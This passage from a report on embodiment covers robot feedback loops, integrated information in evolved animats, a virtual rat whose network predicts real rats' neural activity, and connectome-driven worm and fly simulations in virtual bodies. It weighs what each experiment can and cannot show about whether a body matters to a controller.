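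Even with an intact loop, the flow depended on how often the ball moved. The flow from image to movement peaked at 0.29 bits when the ball jumped every 5 steps, 0.23 bits when it jumped every 20 and 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100. When the ball stayed still, the flow was not significant, although the robot would still have turned its head if someone had moved the ball. Transfer entropy therefore indicates how much a robot is using its loop, and a low value does not prove that the loop is open. The same would apply to the person holding a bottle still.

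Lungarella and Sporns also changed what a robot had learned and the shape of its eye:

- A four-legged robot learned to approach red objects because they triggered a reward, and information flowed from red areas of the image to its head movements at up to 0.449 bits. When the reward switched to blue objects, the flow from red areas fell and the flow from blue areas rose to 0.412 bits.
- In a simulated wheeled robot, concentrating the light sensors at the centre of the eye increased the flow between the image and the wheels in both directions, although the robot behaved in much the same way.

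The second result clearly shows a body changing the flow of information while the controller stays the same. However, the controllers were colour-detection programs, not models of cortex. The comparison with the old motor signal cut the loop, but it also changed the pictures the camera received, because the head stopped following the ball. The different pictures alone could explain the loss of order in the image. Replaying the original pictures would have restored that order without restoring the loop.

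### Replaying the input

In *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016) did replay the input. Their simulated robot has two wheels, sensors for two kinds of light, and a controller made of three oscillators, each standing for a large group of neurons. The connections between the oscillators change with activity. An evolutionary algorithm produced a controller that could keep choosing one kind of light for several trials and then switch to the other.

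The researchers compared this robot with a passive version of the same controller, which received sensory input recorded from the active robot. They described the controller at each moment by nine yes-or-no values, three for the oscillators and six for the connections. They counted its metastable states, which are combinations that occur more often than any combination differing in one value. The active controller had 13 such states and the passive one about 11. When the researchers also included which light the robot reached, the counts were about 17 and 13. In the active robot, but not in the passive version, the connections gradually came to predict which light the robot would choose several trials later.

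In the example of the eye and the light, by contrast, the replay produced exactly the same neural activity. The results probably differ because Aguilera and colleagues started their simulations from random initial states, so the passive controller was presumably in a different state from the one that had produced its input. Unlike a live loop, a recording can't adjust the input to the controller's current state. Their experiment therefore shows that live feedback has a causal effect, but it does not test whether interaction matters when the neural activity is identical.

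Noise can cause the same kind of mismatch. *Real-time closed-loop protocol to assess neural variability in temporal coding* (2026) compares closed-loop and open-loop stimulation as ways to make a single model neuron fire more regularly. Without noise, both worked. With 0.45% noise, only closed-loop stimulation worked, since it could respond to what the neuron was doing. The neuron had no body, so a loop can have this effect without passing through one.

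Live feedback can also affect how a network learns. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained two identical networks of 100 simple units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. At each step, the mass has a position p and a velocity v, and the network applies a push u:

- p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)
- v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

The network senses the position of the mass but not its velocity. One network learned in a closed loop, by pushing the mass and adjusting its connections to reduce the distance from the target. The other learned in an open loop, by receiving random numbers as input and copying the responses of a third network that had already learned the task.

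The closed-loop network first learned to push against the displacement, with u = −k·p for a small positive k. This helps briefly, but the mass overshoots, and its swings grow by a factor of √(1 + k) at every step. If k is 0.04, the swings grow by about 2% per step and become about 2.7 times as large over a 50-step trial. To stop this, the network has to estimate the velocity from the positions it has sensed. Its performance hardly improved until it learned to do this.

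The open-loop network learned differently. Partway through training, it would have performed much worse if connected to the mass, even though its copying had not become noticeably worse. An error that barely matters for random inputs can be serious in a closed loop, because each push affects everything that follows. By the end of training, the two networks controlled the mass in similar ways.

The networks had different inputs and training signals, so feedback may not be the only reason their learning differed. A stricter comparison would train the second network on the exact inputs the first received. Still, one would expect the similar outcome if the dependence on a body is only developmental, because the second network acquired the skill without ever controlling the mass, by copying a network that had already learned the task.

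### Integrated information in evolved animats

None of these experiments measures consciousness, but integrated information theory offers a way to do so. According to *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), consciousness is identical with integrated information, written Φ. This is roughly how much more a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states than its parts do separately.

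An early version of the measure compares how uncertain the previous state remains once the present state is known. For a given division of the system into parts, it is

Σ H(part before | part now) − H(whole before | whole now)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The calculation uses the division across which the parts are most nearly independent, with a correction for their size.

If two switches, each equally likely to be on or off, copy each other at every step, the present state of one gives no information about its own previous state, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each. The present state of the pair fully determines the pair's previous state, so the result is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. If each switch copies itself instead, the pair's previous state is still fully determined, but so is each switch's, so the result is zero and the pair is not integrated.

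*Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) applied this measure to animats, small simulated agents with evolving controllers. Each animat has six sensors, two motor elements and four internal elements, each either on or off. It moves through a maze of walls that each have one door. A signal in each doorway shows the direction of the next door but disappears once the animat has passed through, so the best animats have to remember it.

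The team ran 64 evolutions of 50,000 generations each. Across the runs, animats that performed better near the end also had more integrated information in their most integrated group of elements, with a rank correlation of 0.937 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). Performance correlated less strongly, at 0.63, with how well an animat's sensors predicted its next motor output.

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested how the task affects this relationship. Their animats have two sensors, four internal elements and two motors, and must catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The team used a later version of Φ, which is calculated from what each mechanism would do in every possible state. For each task, they followed 50 lines of descent over 60,000 generations.

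| Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Average final success | Average correlation between Φ and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | Size 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| Size 1 | Size 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

These correlations were measured along each line of descent over time, whereas the figure of 0.937 was measured across the end points of separate runs, so the two are not directly comparable. In the table, the correlation was strongest for the last task, which requires the most memory. In the first task, 13 lines reached perfect success, 7 of them with a Φ of zero. Those seven stored their memories in elements that fed back only to themselves, like the switches that copy themselves. An agent can therefore control its body perfectly in a closed loop without any integrated information.

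Albantakis and colleagues also evolved animats with one of the two sensors disabled. Average success in the first task fell to 83%, but the animats evolved higher Φ. They could no longer tell the blocks apart in a single step and had to combine what they sensed over several. Disabling one of the motors also led to higher Φ. By this measure, a body with more sensors and motors does not necessarily produce a more conscious controller. Other agents can also affect Φ. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, Φ was lower in animats whose success during evolution had not depended on interacting with others.

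An animat's wiring evolves along with its behaviour, so these studies do not hold the neural model fixed. They show which controllers a task favours, and they include no animats that evolved without a body. Φ also does not depend on whether the loop is closed. In the block-catching animats, the sensors and motors cannot belong to the integrated group, and the elements follow fixed rules without noise. If a researcher replayed an animat's sensory input from the same starting state, its internal elements would go through the same states and its Φ would be the same. Edlund and colleagues note that a brain that dreams instead of acting could still have high integrated information.

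If integrated information theory is right, a body matters because it favours the evolution of integrated wiring, and a controller that already has such wiring can do without a body. If the theory is wrong, Φ measures only complexity, and Edlund and colleagues caution that even this use needs testing on more complex networks. The foetus and robot experiments, which do not depend on the theory, show that bodies and live feedback can change what a network learns and how its activity unfolds, but an unconscious controller could show all the same effects.

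## Virtual rodents compared with recorded brain activity

Researchers at Harvard University and Google DeepMind compared a simulation with living animals, whereas the experiments with altered bodies and cut loops mostly compared one simulation with another. They trained an artificial neural network to make a virtual rat move as real rats had moved, then checked how well the network's activity predicted the firing of neurons in the real rats' brains.

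The virtual rat has a richer body than the models that reach for a target or hit a ball, and its loop is closed. However, its controller is an artificial neural network, not a model of cortex. Its simple units add up their weighted inputs and output a number instead of firing spikes, and training, not anatomy, sets the strengths of their connections.

### A rat's body in a physics simulator

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) based a virtual body on laboratory rats. They weighed the limbs and organs of two dead animals and measured the body segments of seven rats. The virtual body runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo and has 38 actuators. Actuators in the tail, spine and neck pull tendons that each bend several joints at once.

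The virtual rat senses its joint angles, its acceleration, which way is up, and contact with its paws. A camera on its head supplies a 64-by-64-pixel image. The virtual rat has no whiskers, hearing or sense of smell, and far fewer touch sensors than a real rat.

A single network learned four tasks through reinforcement learning: jumping over gaps in a corridor, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching a ball twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart. The network received no signal identifying the task and had to infer it from the camera image. The simulation closes both loops that Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe, since turning the head changes the camera image and pushing against the ground changes the posture.

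Units in the network's core changed their activity over 1 to 10 seconds, and their patterns differed from task to task. Units nearer the motor output changed within a second, and some of their patterns recurred whenever the rat made the same movement in another task. Silencing 64 units in the last layer disrupted a spinning jump that the rat used to reach the ball. When Merel and colleagues silenced core units instead, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed.

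The virtual rat galloped at 4 to 5 strides per second, as real rats do, but no real rat had made exactly the same movements. This made a moment-by-moment comparison with a living brain impossible. The next study solved this problem by having the virtual rat copy a real rat's movements.

### Inverse dynamics at one joint

To copy a movement, a controller has to find the forces that will produce it. This calculation is called inverse dynamics. Forward dynamics is the opposite calculation, from forces to the movement that results. For a forearm that swings up and down at the elbow, the inverse calculation is

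torque = I·α + b·ω + m·g·r·sin θ

Torque is turning force. θ is the forearm's angle from hanging straight down, ω its speed of rotation and α its acceleration. I is the forearm's resistance to being turned, b the friction in the joint, m its mass, g the strength of gravity and r the distance from the elbow to the forearm's centre of mass.

Suppose that I is 0.04, b is 0.1 and m·g·r is 2 in standard units, which is about right for a one-kilogram forearm with its centre of mass 20 centimetres from the elbow. The required torque, in newton-metres, is then as follows:

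| Desired movement | Inertia | Friction | Gravity | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the forearm horizontal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Swing up through horizontal, with ω = 2 and α = 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Swing down through horizontal, with ω = −2 and α = −10 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Swing forwards through the hanging position, with ω = 2 and α = 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The same acceleration takes 2.6 newton-metres of torque in one posture and 0.6 in another, so the controller needs both the desired movement and the limb's current state. The calculation gets harder with more joints, because moving one joint exerts forces on the others. The general equation in *Towards a Naturalistic Brain-Machine Interface* has an extra term for these forces.

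A neuron involved in such a calculation should reflect a mixture of goal, posture and physics, so its firing might not closely match any single measurement of the movement, including the torque.

### Learning to copy a real rat

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained a network to do this calculation for the whole body. Several cameras had filmed freely moving rats, and software had located 23 points on each rat's body 50 times a second. A program then worked out which joint angles would put the virtual rat in the same pose.

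This kind of training is called imitation learning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, describe a later version of the system with a similar design. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. An encoder network receives the next five poses of the recorded rat, expressed relative to the virtual rat's present pose.
2. It compresses them into a short list of numbers, with some random variation, which Zhang and colleagues call the "motor intention".
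3. A decoder network combines this list with the present state of the virtual body, including joint angles and speeds, and sends a command to every actuator.
4. The simulator moves the body, and the cycle starts again.

A reward tells the training program how close the copy is. It has separate terms for the body's position, its orientation, its joint angles and the positions of its paws and head. Each term has the form

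r = e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from the recorded pose and σ sets how strict the term is. A perfect match earns 1, an error equal to σ earns 0.61, and an error three times as large earns 0.01. If the virtual rat falls over or strays too far from the recording, the program stops the attempt and starts another.

The loop passes the intervention test because holding one of the virtual rat's paws would change its joint angles and the inputs to both the encoder and the decoder. But the recording still determines where the rat goes and what it does there, much as recorded monkey neurons determined the target in the two-target reaching model.

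### What the network predicted

Aldarondo and colleagues compared the network with neurons in two regions of the rats' brains, the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum, which is the part of the basal ganglia concerned with movement.

Researchers make this comparison by fitting a formula that predicts a neuron's spikes from a set of measurements, then scoring it on data left out of the fitting. The measurements can be features of the rat's movement, such as joint angles, or the activity of the network's units while the virtual rat copies that movement. In both regions, the network's activity predicted the neurons' spikes better than any feature of the movement did. Aldarondo and colleagues conclude that this is consistent with both regions carrying out inverse dynamics.

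They also found that random variation in the network predicted how the neurons' variability changed between behaviours. They relate this to the minimal intervention principle, according to which a good controller corrects only the errors that would spoil the task.

The earlier virtual rat showed how a body can contribute to such variability. All the noise was in its motor commands and reached the units only through the senses, after the body had moved. Even so, the units' activity varied less than usual in the interval between the two taps on the ball, when timing mattered most.

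In *Author Correction* (August 2025), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues explain that a bug had deleted some spikes at regular intervals, which made the quality checks reject neurons that the team had tracked well. Fixing the bug raised the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. One of the main comparisons now covers 1,788 striatal neurons, up from 732, and 1,095 cortical neurons, up from 769.

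The team reports that every result still holds, with effects of similar size. This is mildly reassuring because more than half of the striatal neurons in the corrected analysis were not in the original one. But they come from the same recordings, so the correction is not a substitute for replication in other animals.

### Other bodies and faster training

The original system needed a large computing cluster. Zhang and colleagues rewrote it for graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of bodies at once, and applied it to five animals. In the table, a training step is one cycle of sensing and acting, and the last column gives the number of steps each network took to reach 95% of its best score.

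| Body | What moves it | Movements copied | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse arm | 9 muscles | Reaching | 10 million |
| Fruit fly | 61 joint motors | Walking | 120 million |
| Stick insect | Joint motors | Walking | 130 million |
| Worm | 95 muscles | Crawling | 520 million |
| Rat | 38 joint motors | Walking, rearing, grooming | 650 million |

The virtual rat's median error was about 7 millimetres, or less than about 5% of an adult rat's length. Although the network had trained on five-second clips, about 83% of its attempts to follow much longer recordings lasted at least two minutes before the rat strayed too far. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of about 10 millimetres and a survival rate of about 40%. They also reported that training took 6 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, 20 on a consumer one, and more than 30 without a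 graphics processor.

These times help explain why researchers use such simple units. The fly's network acts 500 times per simulated second, so its 120 million steps amount to about 67 hours of walking. Simulating those hours with a single copy would take 58 days at the best speed of the million-neuron mouse on the Neurorobotics Platform, and 55 years at the speed of the detailed motor cortex model.

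Zhang and colleagues also reused the trained decoder for new tasks. They froze its connections and trained a second network to supply the motor intentions. This allowed the virtual rat to learn to climb out of the hilly bowl, which a network trained from scratch to control torques could not do.

On flat ground, the network trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second with a jittery, unnatural gait. The rat with the reused decoder stepped much like a real one but could not exceed about 0.6 metres per second, near the top of the range of speeds in the recordings. Reaching the required speed therefore did not show that a network controlled the body as a rat does.

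The designers also influenced how much the decoder relied on the body by adding noise to its body signals during training, which made it depend more on the motor intention. More noise allowed higher speeds later but made the gait less natural. Two controllers with the same body and the same closed loop can therefore differ in how much they use body signals.

### The same reach with different muscle activity

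The virtual rat's joints have motors instead of muscles. Because muscles outnumber independent joint movements, a network that controls muscles can copy an animal's movement perfectly while using different muscles from the animal. Zhang and colleagues accept that their controllers may not send the same commands as the animal's nervous system did.

Leonardis, Nagamori and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, tested this with recordings from muscles. Their virtual mouse forelimb has nine muscles and can move in four ways, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. It copied 46 reaches for a drop of water by one living mouse with electrodes in its biceps and triceps.

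When the reward depended only on matching the joint angles, the virtual limb followed the real one to within a millimetre on average, but its biceps was far more active than the mouse's. Adding a penalty for strong commands brought the biceps activity closer to the recording, but it made little difference to the triceps and tended to make the copied movement less accurate.

The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. It comes from one mouse reaching for one target. The results section reports a better fit for the biceps, but the discussion describes the error as growing with the penalty. The excess biceps activity is still a clear example of the wrong commands producing an accurate movement.

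Other groups have built more complete muscular bodies. *A Whole-Body Musculoskeletal Model of the Mouse* (Tata Ramalingasetty, Danner and colleagues, 2021) provides an open-source model. Wang-Chen and Ramdya discuss a forelimb with 50 muscles that DeWolf and colleagues built in 2024 to study how mice adapt their movements muscle by muscle.

### What a match in activity shows

The match between the virtual rat's network activity and the real rats' brain activity is a substantial result because the network learned only from the rats' movements, not from recordings of their brains. The most likely explanation is that both must move a rat's body against gravity and inertia, and that this task favours certain kinds of solution.

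A rival explanation is that a large network contains many mixtures of posture, speed and goal, and some of them will resemble a neuron's firing whatever the network computes. The network's advantage over the movement features does not rule this out. A better test is to compare it with networks of similar size that receive the same information but compute something else.

A network can also achieve this kind of match without a body. In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, researchers recorded monkeys' muscles and motor cortex as the monkeys turned a pedal at different speeds, then trained networks to output the recorded muscle activity. The networks' activity accounted for single neurons better than the muscle activity did, even though the networks did not move anything. The monkeys' bodies influenced the networks only through the muscle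 recordings used in training.

If the virtual rat's network received an exact replay of its input, its units would go through the same states and predict the real neurons' activity as well as they did in the live run. The comparison with brain recordings therefore cannot show whether a body is connected at the time. It is evidence that the physics of a body shapes neural activity, which fits developmental or causal dependence but has no bearing on constitutive dependence.

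The network and the brain region can also have similar activity but different roles. Merel and colleagues took the two-tap task from an experiment by Kawai and colleagues (2015), who found that rats need their motor cortex to learn a motor skill but not to perform it. The motor cortex might therefore carry signals that look like inverse dynamics while other parts of the brain produce the movement. In the virtual rat, every command comes from the network. To test whether the roles match, researchers could silence part of the network, use the result to predict how a rat's movement will change, and then silence the matching region in a rat.

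### Why the controller is not a cortical simulation

The same network predicted activity in both the motor cortex and the striatum. The cortex has layers and sends most of its long-range signals through excitatory neurons, whereas the striatum has no layers and consists mainly of inhibitory neurons. Because one network resembles both regions on this measure, the measure cannot depend much on the anatomy specific to cortex.

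The network has none of that anatomy. Zhang and colleagues did little to map its structure onto known brain regions, and they did not try to imitate how animals learn. In their version, the encoder and decoder pass signals in one direction, from input to output. The decoder has no memory of its own, so its activity at each step depends only on its current input. The simulated foetal cortex, by contrast, stayed active without any input.

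Its connection to the body is also simpler than an animal's. The decoder reads the joint angles directly. Almani and colleagues explain that in a mammal, signals take time to travel between body and brain, and animals need predictions to make up for the delay. Mammals also send copies of motor commands to the cerebellum, which has no counterpart in the virtual rat.

*Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* describes nearly the opposite arrangement. Its brain model has spiking neurons, cortical layers and distinct cell types, but its mouse has only one movable forelimb, with six muscles. Pyramidal-tract neurons in layer 5B of the motor cortex drive the muscles, and layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex receives the muscle lengths. This closes the loop that was open in the million-neuron mouse, but the model does not have the virtual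 rat's range of behaviour.

For a computational functionalist, the difference in anatomy need not matter if the network performs the computations on which consciousness depends. But the match with the rats' brains concerns inverse dynamics, which engineers also calculate for robot arms, using equations like the one for the elbow. If the virtual rat's network shares that calculation with a rat's brain, this gives little reason to think the network shares the rat's experience.

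Researchers could narrow the gap by building known circuits into the controller, an approach that *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) explores. No one has a complete wiring diagram of a rat's brain to copy, but such diagrams exist for a worm and a fruit fly. Researchers have connected simulations based on them to virtual bodies.

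## Worm and fly nervous systems in virtual bodies

This report covers worms and fruit flies, which have no cortex, because researchers have joined a nearly complete connectome (a map of the neurons and the synapses between them) to a model of the whole body only for animals this small. The virtual rat's controller got its connections from training, whereas a connectome lets modellers copy a real animal's wiring and then study how much of the virtual animal's behaviour comes from that wiring and how much from what they had to add.

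As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of a synapse or the electrical properties of a neuron. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from other experiments, or adjust them until the model does what it should.

### A worm with detailed neurons

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Wang-Chen and Ramdya review models including BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates the loops between the worm's brain, body and environment, using biophysically detailed models of 136 of the neurons. The connectome determines which of these neurons connect, and the team fitted the connection strengths so that the activity resembled recordings from living worms. The virtual worm zigzags through simulated fluid towards an attractive target, much as real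 worms do.

The loop is closed, because if a researcher held the worm still, it would get no closer to the target and its sensory neurons would receive a different signal. So biophysically detailed neurons can control a body in a closed loop, at least when there are only about a hundred of them.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation the same year. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

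w_ij = c·s_j·N_ij

N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Modellers infer the sign from the chemical the neuron probably releases. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, so a connection with 20 synapses is four times as strong as one with 5, wherever the two are. Mineault says the team found c by trial and error.

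When the team activated sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to motor neurons of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Stimulating touch neurons in the antennae activated neurons that trigger grooming. The wiring explains most of these results, because the model has only one adjustable constant, which leaves little room to tune it towards the desired answer. However, researchers choose which sensory neurons to stimulate, and the motor neurons have no body to move, so their activity can't change the sensory input.

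### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this brain model in a virtual body. The fly walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The program calculates the brain's response to its input, simulates the body for 15 milliseconds, and repeats.

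| Event in the virtual world | Neurons that Eon stimulates | Neurons that Eon reads | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust on the antennae | Touch neurons of the antennae | Descending neurons for antennal grooming | Grooming |
| Taste of food in the surroundings | Taste neurons | DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, oDN1 for speed | Walking towards the food |
| Contact with sugar | Taste neurons | MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis | Feeding |

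Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons, and Eon reads only a few.

The connectome determines how activity spreads from the neurons in the second column to those in the third. Eon chose the rest by hand, including how strongly a taste excites the taste neurons and how sharply a given firing rate turns the fly. The brain model's signals go to controllers that move the legs. These had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, through the same kind of training as the virtual rat. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

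The loop is closed for taste, because if someone held the fly in place, it would never reach the banana and its taste neurons would receive different input. The fly's view also changes as it walks, and a model of its visual system passes activity to the brain model, but Eon calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on Eon's claims, suggests replacing the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forwards. The video would look much the same, because the body's controllers supply the lifelike movements. The developers of NeuroMechFly had already shown similar behaviour without any connectome. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience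 institute, says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

Turaga is probably right about the walking. The choice between behaviours is better evidence that the connectome matters, since a random network would have no particular tendency to activate the grooming neurons in response to dust. But Shiu's model had already produced that response without a body, and Eon reports no comparison with a random network that would show what embodiment added.

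Eon's fly also lacks the ventral nerve cord, which has roughly 15,000 neurons. A later connectome of a female fly, which includes the cord, suggests that this omission is serious for a study of embodiment. According to The Transmitter, the team that produced the connectome estimated how strongly each neuron influences the others and found that a body part's sensory neurons mostly influence the output neurons of the same part. Many of the most direct loops between a fly's body and its nervous system would therefore bypass the brain.

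### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues at the University of Washington answered it with a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual fly that walks with the connectome of a worm. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. The fly's body sends sensory signals to a simulated network of the worm's 302 neurons. The match between the fly's senses and the worm's neurons makes no biological sense.
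2. Activity spreads through the worm network, whose connections and other settings stay fixed throughout.
3. An artificial neural network reads the worm's motor neurons and turns their activity into commands for the fly's legs.
4. The legs move, which changes the sensory signals.

The team used reinforcement learning to train the artificial network to copy recorded movements of walking flies, with the same software that Zhang and colleagues used for the virtual rat. After training, the virtual fly walked realistically.

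The sphinx passes the intervention test because holding one of its legs would change the signals to the worm neurons. It also contains a real connectome. But no animal has such a nervous system, so the closed loop and lifelike walking can't be evidence that the model faithfully represents an animal's brain.

The team's explanation is reservoir computing. In this technique, a fixed network turns its input into many different signals, and a trained readout combines them into the output it needs. Very few signals can be enough. Suppose that the activity of two neurons follows sin ωt and cos ωt, two rhythms a quarter of a cycle apart. Because

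sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ·sin ωt + sin φ·cos ωt

the readout can produce the same rhythm with any delay φ by choosing two weights. It could set the timing of all six legs in this way, whichever animal the neurons came from. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even a network as small as the worm's, with about 300 neurons, has enough randomness in it for deep learning to map its activity to a fly's legs and move them in a reasonable way.

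Brunton and colleagues assert that a random network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, but they did not test this. One of the three reviewers whose comments the journal eLife published asked for three controls:

- replace the connectome with a randomly connected network
- shuffle the worm's connections
- use some other simple system that changes over time

If the fly walked equally well in every case, the worm's wiring would be irrelevant. Removing the middle network would also show whether the trained network needed it.

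The other reviewers questioned whether the model is meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and flies probably walk using simple rhythm-generating circuits, so the trained network may be using a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. One of them expected this to be harder with behaviour that is not rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how anyone who had not built the model to be useless could have recognised that from its results alone. The first reviewer thought the warning should cover every model with many adjustable numbers, however its makers fit them. This reviewer also noted that modellers defend reinforcement learning as a stand-in for an animal's own development and learning.

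These objections weaken the claim that the worm connectome contributed nothing, but a single counterexample is still enough to show that lifelike walking does not imply a faithful brain model. This also holds when the connectome comes from the right species. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave a trained controller the structure of the fly's own connectome. How well such a controller walks is weak evidence of what the wiring contributes until someone trains a rewired version in the same way.

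Brunton and Tuthill have also shown how a connectome can explain something without a trained readout. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the fly's nerve cord and stimulated its descending neurons to find which ones made the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. DNg100, already known as a command neuron for walking, had the strongest effect. The team then removed neurons from the simulation until it reached a minimal circuit of two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron that still produced the rhythm. The model has no body and receives no sensory feedback, so people can't be persuaded by a lifelike gait. Its result is a specific claim about three neurons, which experimenters can test in living flies.

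### The male fly connectome and the games

Eon's fly had no nerve cord because the 2024 connectome stops at the neck. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, made with Janelia and other partners. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, and according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), correcting it took 44 person-years. The connections through the neck are intact, so modellers can follow a signal from the eye through the brain and nerve cord to the leg motor neurons.

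Within days, programmers had connected simulations of this nervous system to video games. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, made a fly for Minecraft in two days with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes a version of Super Mario 64 in which Mario runs straight into walls. The software engineer Alex Wormuth used the connectome to play the shooting game Doom. Gizmodo reports that each picture stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity operates the controls, and two dopamine cells receive a pulse as reinforcement when the player is hurt. The network can learn from this pulse only if its synapses can change, which they cannot in Shiu's original model.

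Moving in Doom changes the next picture, so these games pass the first part of the intervention test, as the racket-ball game did. The second part is to alter the picture and see whether the movements change. Mineault reports that a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber would probably do badly on this part. The fly's creator said it had overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the connections themselves, which Mineault says makes the connectome "beside the point".

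*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), which documents a hobby project using the same connectome, gives a reason why vision fails. In a living fly, the cells in the first stages of the visual system signal with small, continuous changes in voltage rather than spikes. When a modeller replaces them with neurons that send nothing until they reach a threshold, the signal dies out. In the project, the neurons that should carry it onwards fired 0.9 times a second whatever the camera showed.

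The project's maker therefore skipped these stages. Ordinary image software measures movement in a webcam picture and injects current into the fly's motion-detecting neurons. The wiring works from those neurons onward. One direction of image movement made the left steering neuron DNa02 fire 26 times a second and the right one twice. An approaching object made the giant fibre, which triggers escape, fire 132 times a second.

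The simulated leg motor neurons set the speed of two motors, one on each side of a small walking machine. Its linkages turn the rotation into steps, so the gait again comes from the body. Signals from the machine's motion sensor go to the neurons of the fly's balance organs, and the motor speeds go to neurons that sense leg position. Holding the machine still would change both signals. The loop is therefore closed for balance and leg position, but it is open for vision because the webcam plugs into the computer and its input is not part of this feedback.

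This simulation also has a fault caused by its missing physiology. Any stimulus above a certain strength sets off about 410 neurons in the areas for smell and memory, which then fire 400 times a second indefinitely because the model neurons don't fatigue. Computing speed is no longer an obstacle at this scale, since the simulation runs at a real-time factor of 1.46 on a consumer graphics card.

### A fly with muscles and sensors

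In November 2026, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a more complete model, a virtual fly, at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that the team connected each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals. 许 describes no trained walking controllers like Eon's. The team has not released the model or published a peer-reviewed paper on it, according to Vazquez (2026), in *Crean una mosca virtual que camina y gira gracias al mapa*.

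The method extends a 2024 study of the fly's visual system by some of the same researchers. They built a network with connections taken from the connectome, trained it to detect moving objects, and found that its predictions of individual neurons' activity resembled recordings from living flies. The new model also takes its wiring from the connectome and uses machine learning to set values that the connectome does not specify. Without a paper, outsiders cannot tell how many values the team trained, or on what data.

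The first tests examined more than the gait's appearance. When the researchers prompted the fly to walk left or right, its descending neurons were active in patterns like those seen in living flies making similar movements. When they activated the same neurons while the fly walked straight ahead, it turned. The first result would be most convincing if training used no recordings of those neurons. The second shows that the neurons affect the model's movement rather than merely varying with it. The comparison between the virtual rat and real rats could not show this for the brain regions involved.

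The body's receptors send signals to the nervous system when the body touches its surroundings, so locking a leg would change the input the nervous system later receives. Judging by the available descriptions, this is the closest anyone has come to a closed loop through a fly's own wiring, from receptors to muscles. The team expects some of the model's predictions to be wrong.

### Claims of uploading

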